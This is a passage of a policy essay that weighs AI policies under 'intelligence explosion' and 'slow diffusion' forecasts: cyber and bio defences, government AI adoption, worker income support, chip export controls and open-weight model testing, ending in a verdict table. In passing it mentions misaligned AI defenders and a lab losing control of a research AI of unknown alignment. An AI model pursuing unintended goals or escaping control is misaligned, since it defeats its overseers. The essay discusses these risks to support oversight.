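The best evidence for this argument comes from software that finds flaws in other software. Fuzzers, for example, run a program with vast numbers of unusual inputs until it crashes. Anyone can download them, and for years they have searched for vulnerabilities on a scale no person could match. They became mainly defensive tools because software makers could use them too and had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes were painful. In the early years of the commercial internet, 15-year-olds took down leading shopping sites. They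 expect trouble this time as well, particularly for schools, hospitals and power grids.

The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading a capability makes it easier to respond to a crisis. It suggests that a government trying to cut off terrorists' money would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It also warns that AI defenders offer no protection if they are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. These are good objections to making powerful AI available to everyone, but not to fixing a hospital's software, the less controversial half of the resilience argument.

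Delay and defence can also be more effective together. Suppose open-weight models match the hacking ability of the best closed models after six months, close to Epoch AI's estimate, and safeguards keep attackers from misusing the closed models until then. A hospital that needs nine months to find and fix its security flaws would be exposed for three months, while one that needs four months would not be exposed at all. Without the six-month delay, the faster hospital would be exposed for four months. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a version of this reasoning, since they think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

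In biology, an attacker who gets advice from AI still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials therefore help whether the advice came from AI or a textbook. Chan and colleagues add a reason to start early. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine and give it to each patient.

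These defences would be useful against ordinary hackers and natural epidemics even if an intelligence explosion never comes. But they are politically difficult, because protecting thousands of hospitals requires money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, whereas the executive branch can restrict one AI company with a letter. That may be why the government still had no enforceable rules on DNA screening a year after the Action Plan called for them.

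### Government adoption as preparation for an explosion

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) argues that people who take an intelligence explosion seriously should care whether civil servants use AI. Lizka Vaintrob of Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives three reasons for US agencies to adopt AI soon.

Her most direct reason is that if AI companies move much faster than the officials who oversee them, those officials will not understand what is happening in time to respond. As with a lagging rival, the same delay leaves an agency further behind when progress is faster. An agency that uses each model 18 months after the labs do is 18 months of progress behind at today's pace. If progress became ten times as fast and the delay stayed the same, its tools would eventually be behind by what would take 15 years at today's pace.

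Vaintrob also worries about power within the United States. Companies that use AI well could gain money and influence. A government without its own expertise would depend on those companies for advice on how to regulate them. The balance of power between branches of government could also shift if one had far better AI than the others.

Her remaining reason is that she expects the pressure to automate to keep growing, so an agency that holds out now may have to adopt AI in a hurry during a crisis. By then the systems will be more powerful and the agency will have less time to test them. An agency that starts early can learn from small mistakes.

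Some of the uses she suggests would directly help preserve the US lead in AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security could use AI to monitor compliance with export controls, and the government's cybersecurity agency could continuously test important systems for flaws. Her choice of agencies matters because federal AI use has been uneven. When she wrote, the Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had since sped up but remained concentrated in a few large agencies.

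Chan and colleagues recommend using AI in policymaking and preparing emergency plans for mass unemployment, international instability and loss of control over AI. An agency with experience of AI agents would be better placed to write these plans.

Hendrycks and colleagues include adoption among their aims for another reason. If the threat of sabotage deters every state from seeking dominance, as they hope, rivals will still compete, and their national strength will depend on how well they use the AI they can safely build. They therefore want armed forces to adopt AI-enabled weapons and to integrate AI carefully into command. They also want a legal framework for AI agents.

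Adoption also brings dangers that grow as AI becomes more powerful. Vaintrob warns that whoever controls a government's AI systems could misuse them, and that other countries might see rapid American adoption as a threat. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post of *The AI Adoption Gap* still thought she had said too little about the risks, starting with the government's growing dependence on AI. Dependence is a risk because an agency that has dismissed the people who knew how to do the work cannot easily switch the system off.

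Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* raises a more serious concern about AI in the military, the intelligence services and the police. Officials can refuse an unlawful order or delay carrying it out, but this safeguard is lost once AI replaces them. The AI vendor is a poor substitute, because government contracts often forbid it to keep any data on how the agency uses its model. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring government AI to follow the law, publishing the rules that govern its behaviour, and giving the other branches AI tools to check the executive.

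Safeguards also have to be practical. Vaintrob expects agencies to drop burdensome safeguards during a crisis, when they are needed most, so she prefers a few strong measures that staff can apply quickly and that still work as AI improves. She also proposes standby teams of outside experts that agencies could borrow in an emergency. She wants to keep decisions about buying AI separate from decisions about regulating it.

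With such limits, government adoption of AI holds up under both views. It improves services and gives private firms an example to follow under the diffusion view, and it prepares officials for the crisis under the explosion view. If either view is wrong, the agency still has better data and more competent staff. Agencies can most safely begin with work that a person can check and, if necessary, take back. This also follows the joint statement's rule against letting AI run critical systems.

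Rapid adoption without safeguards fails under both views. New York City released a chatbot, apparently without adequate testing, that told businesses to break the law. Narayanan and Kapoor cite it as an example of how haste erodes trust in government, though they also warn that excessive caution drives people to private chatbots for help with taxes and benefits. A few months of testing is a small delay if AI takes decades to spread. If an intelligence explosion is near, skipping those tests could give untrustworthy AI access to important systems just as it becomes hardest to control.

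### Support for workers

Governments can support workers by retraining them or by replacing lost income, but retraining is less likely to help in an intelligence explosion. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, objects that retraining assumes there is other work to move into. AI that matched people at every kind of office work could do the new jobs too, and might help to automate manual work soon afterwards. Retraining therefore depends on AI spreading slowly, though it is fairly inexpensive.

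Income support helps under both views, but its source of funding matters. Employer taxes on wages fund most of American unemployment insurance, which works when only a small share of workers are unemployed. In the *AI 2040* scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, although the economy roughly doubles every year, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo. Taxes on wages couldn't support the other 92%, so the money would have to come from profits or other income.

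Congress could prepare by passing rules that raise benefits, and draw on other taxes, once unemployment exceeds a set level. If AI spread slowly, the extra benefits would rarely be paid, so the rules would cost little. This kind of income support therefore holds up under both views. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour stronger safety nets, partly because such programmes would reduce public anxiety about AI.

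### Targeted chip controls and maximal denial

Targeted controls limit exports of the most advanced chips to China, close smuggling routes and restrict large-scale rental of American compute. Under the explosion view, these controls could lengthen the American lead when it matters most. They do less good under the diffusion view, though Kapoor and Narayanan think reasonable people can disagree about where to draw the line. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to track chips so that terrorists can't get them, a purpose that doesn't depend on rivalry with China.

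Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US once restricted exports of encryption software for fear that criminals would use it. Court rulings and executive action later undid most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking. This comparison is a stronger argument against controls on model weights than against controls on chips, because software is easy to copy, while only a few factories can make advanced chips.

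If no intelligence explosion comes, targeted export controls will have cost American firms some sales and given Chinese chipmakers more customers. The evidence on how much they have slowed China is mixed. They are an acceptable hedge if the government enforces them and reviews them on a fixed date. Unlike better hospital security, though, they are not robust, because they can backfire if restricted goods still reach China.

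Under maximal denial, the United States would refuse China all AI chips and rented compute, including older chips for ordinary products, and press allies to do the same. The extra months of lead might be worth almost any commercial loss if an explosion came within two years, but if it took ten, China would have had time to replace the American supply. Under the diffusion view, the policy also damages relations with countries where American companies hope to sell AI. Judging by the invented scores in the last section, only someone fairly confident in a near explosion should choose it.

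### Limits on open-weight models

Open-weight models are the clearest example of a defence against one danger that can worsen another. Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience measures into four groups. They expect three of the groups to help however AI develops. These include support for a free press, technical expertise in government and early warning systems. The fourth group would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. It includes promoting competition through open models, making AI widely available for defence, and having several regulators instead of one.

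They recommend pursuing that last group cautiously while staying ready to change course. Because a release can't be undone, being ready to change course protects a country only if someone examines the most capable models before they are released.

The two camps are closer on open-source AI than their reputations suggest. The AI Futures Project expects the big companies' closed models to become dangerous well before open ones do, so it prefers to focus on the closed models. It does not recommend banning open-source AI while leaving corporate AI alone. A general US ban on open models would also leave users free to download Chinese ones.

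A general ban therefore makes sense only if an explosion is likely, and even then it is a poor policy as long as other countries release comparable models. Testing the most capable open models before release is easier to justify. Testers would ask what the model adds to what attackers can already get, a question that Narayanan and Kapoor also consider useful. If the diffusion view is right, testing usually just delays release by a few weeks. If the explosion view is right, it is the last chance to stop a model that could automate most AI research. The threshold for testing must be high so that requirements meant for a few large labs don't burden small developers and academics.

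### Whether the common ground is too small

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against expecting too much from compromise, describing the two views as different accounts of cause and effect that people cannot simply average. But they also write that common ground in policy matters more than agreement in beliefs. These positions are consistent. Both sides can support the same measure for different reasons without giving anything up, but if they want opposite measures, a compromise can fail both. For instance, banning half of all open-weight models would leave plenty for attackers to download and still reduce competition.

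The explosion camp instead objects that the shared measures would not be enough. The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies" and shares their support for transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reports. But where the goals conflict, it wants governments to take into account that AI may be the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced.

It also proposes testing any policy by writing a realistic scenario and seeing what the policy changes. In its example, an American lab in 2027 is using an AI system to do research 50 times as fast as before, but doesn't know whether the system is aligned. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. The lab may lose control of the system if it continues, but stopping means giving up its lead. A law that makes developers pay for harm might have prevented some reckless products earlier, but it does not help the lab or the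 White House decide whether to continue.

The joint statement's measures do somewhat better on this test. The White House would learn from reporting that it faced the problem, and expert officials would understand the warning, but they would still have to decide what to do. This is why Kokotajlo and his colleagues went much further in *AI 2040*, less than a year after signing the statement. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes their plan as an arms control deal in which the US and China regulate frontier AI together.

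Yet the more ambitious plan depends on the modest measures. While drafting it, the AI Futures Project wanted the two countries to agree to a pause, but realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist, so it added a crash programme earlier in the scenario to develop it. Governments would also need auditors with access to the labs and officials who could interpret the results. Officials who hold the explosion view should therefore treat the shared list as a first stage, while those who hold the diffusion view can support the list without accepting the treaty.

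Supporters of the diffusion view may worry that the first stage will make the next ones too easy. Kapoor and Narayanan call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on undemonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for that harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models did all three. A skeptic could reasonably fear that a reporting law would give officials the information to issue more such orders. Congress could reduce that risk by letting officials see the reports but not block a model, so that any power to block one would need a separate vote.

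The agreement has had little effect on federal law so far. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan observed that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency, auditing and safe harbours for researchers. The June executive order added only voluntary tests. Although the policies with the broadest support have no powerful opponent in this debate, no single company or agency gains enough from them to push them through.

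### Verdicts policy by policy

| Policy | If an explosion is near | If AI spreads slowly | Cost if the forecast behind it is wrong | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and independent audits | Reveal automated research in time to respond | Provide evidence on use and harm | Staff time; some risk of leaks | Robust |
| Government capacity to evaluate models | Officials can recognise the critical period | Better purchases and clearer rules | A modest payroll | Robust |
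| Security of model weights | A theft is less likely to cancel the lead | Protects trade secrets; keeps hacking tools from criminals | Slower research; isolation keeps models from customers | Basic security and preparations robust; full isolation only on strong evidence |
| Cyber and biological defences | Give slow physical defences a head start | Help against ordinary attacks and epidemics | Public money | Robust |
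| Government adoption with safeguards | Prepares officials for a crisis | Improves services | Dependence on AI; possible misuse by officials | Robust for work that people can check and take back |
| Worker support | Income support helps; retraining may not | Both can help | Retraining for jobs that AI soon takes | Income support robust; retraining a cheap bet on slow diffusion |
| Targeted chip controls | May lengthen the lead when it matters | Limited benefit | Lost sales; a stronger Chinese chip industry | Acceptable hedge if enforced and reviewed |
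| Maximal chip denial | May add more months of lead | Little benefit | Lost markets, influence and allied support | Bet on a near explosion |
| Limits on open-weight models | Can stop an irreversible release | Reduce competition and safety research | Users switch to foreign models | General ban a bet; tests of the most capable models defensible |
| Rapid adoption without safeguards | Exposes important systems at the worst time | Saves months but risks public trust | Failures that are hard to reverse | Fails under both views |
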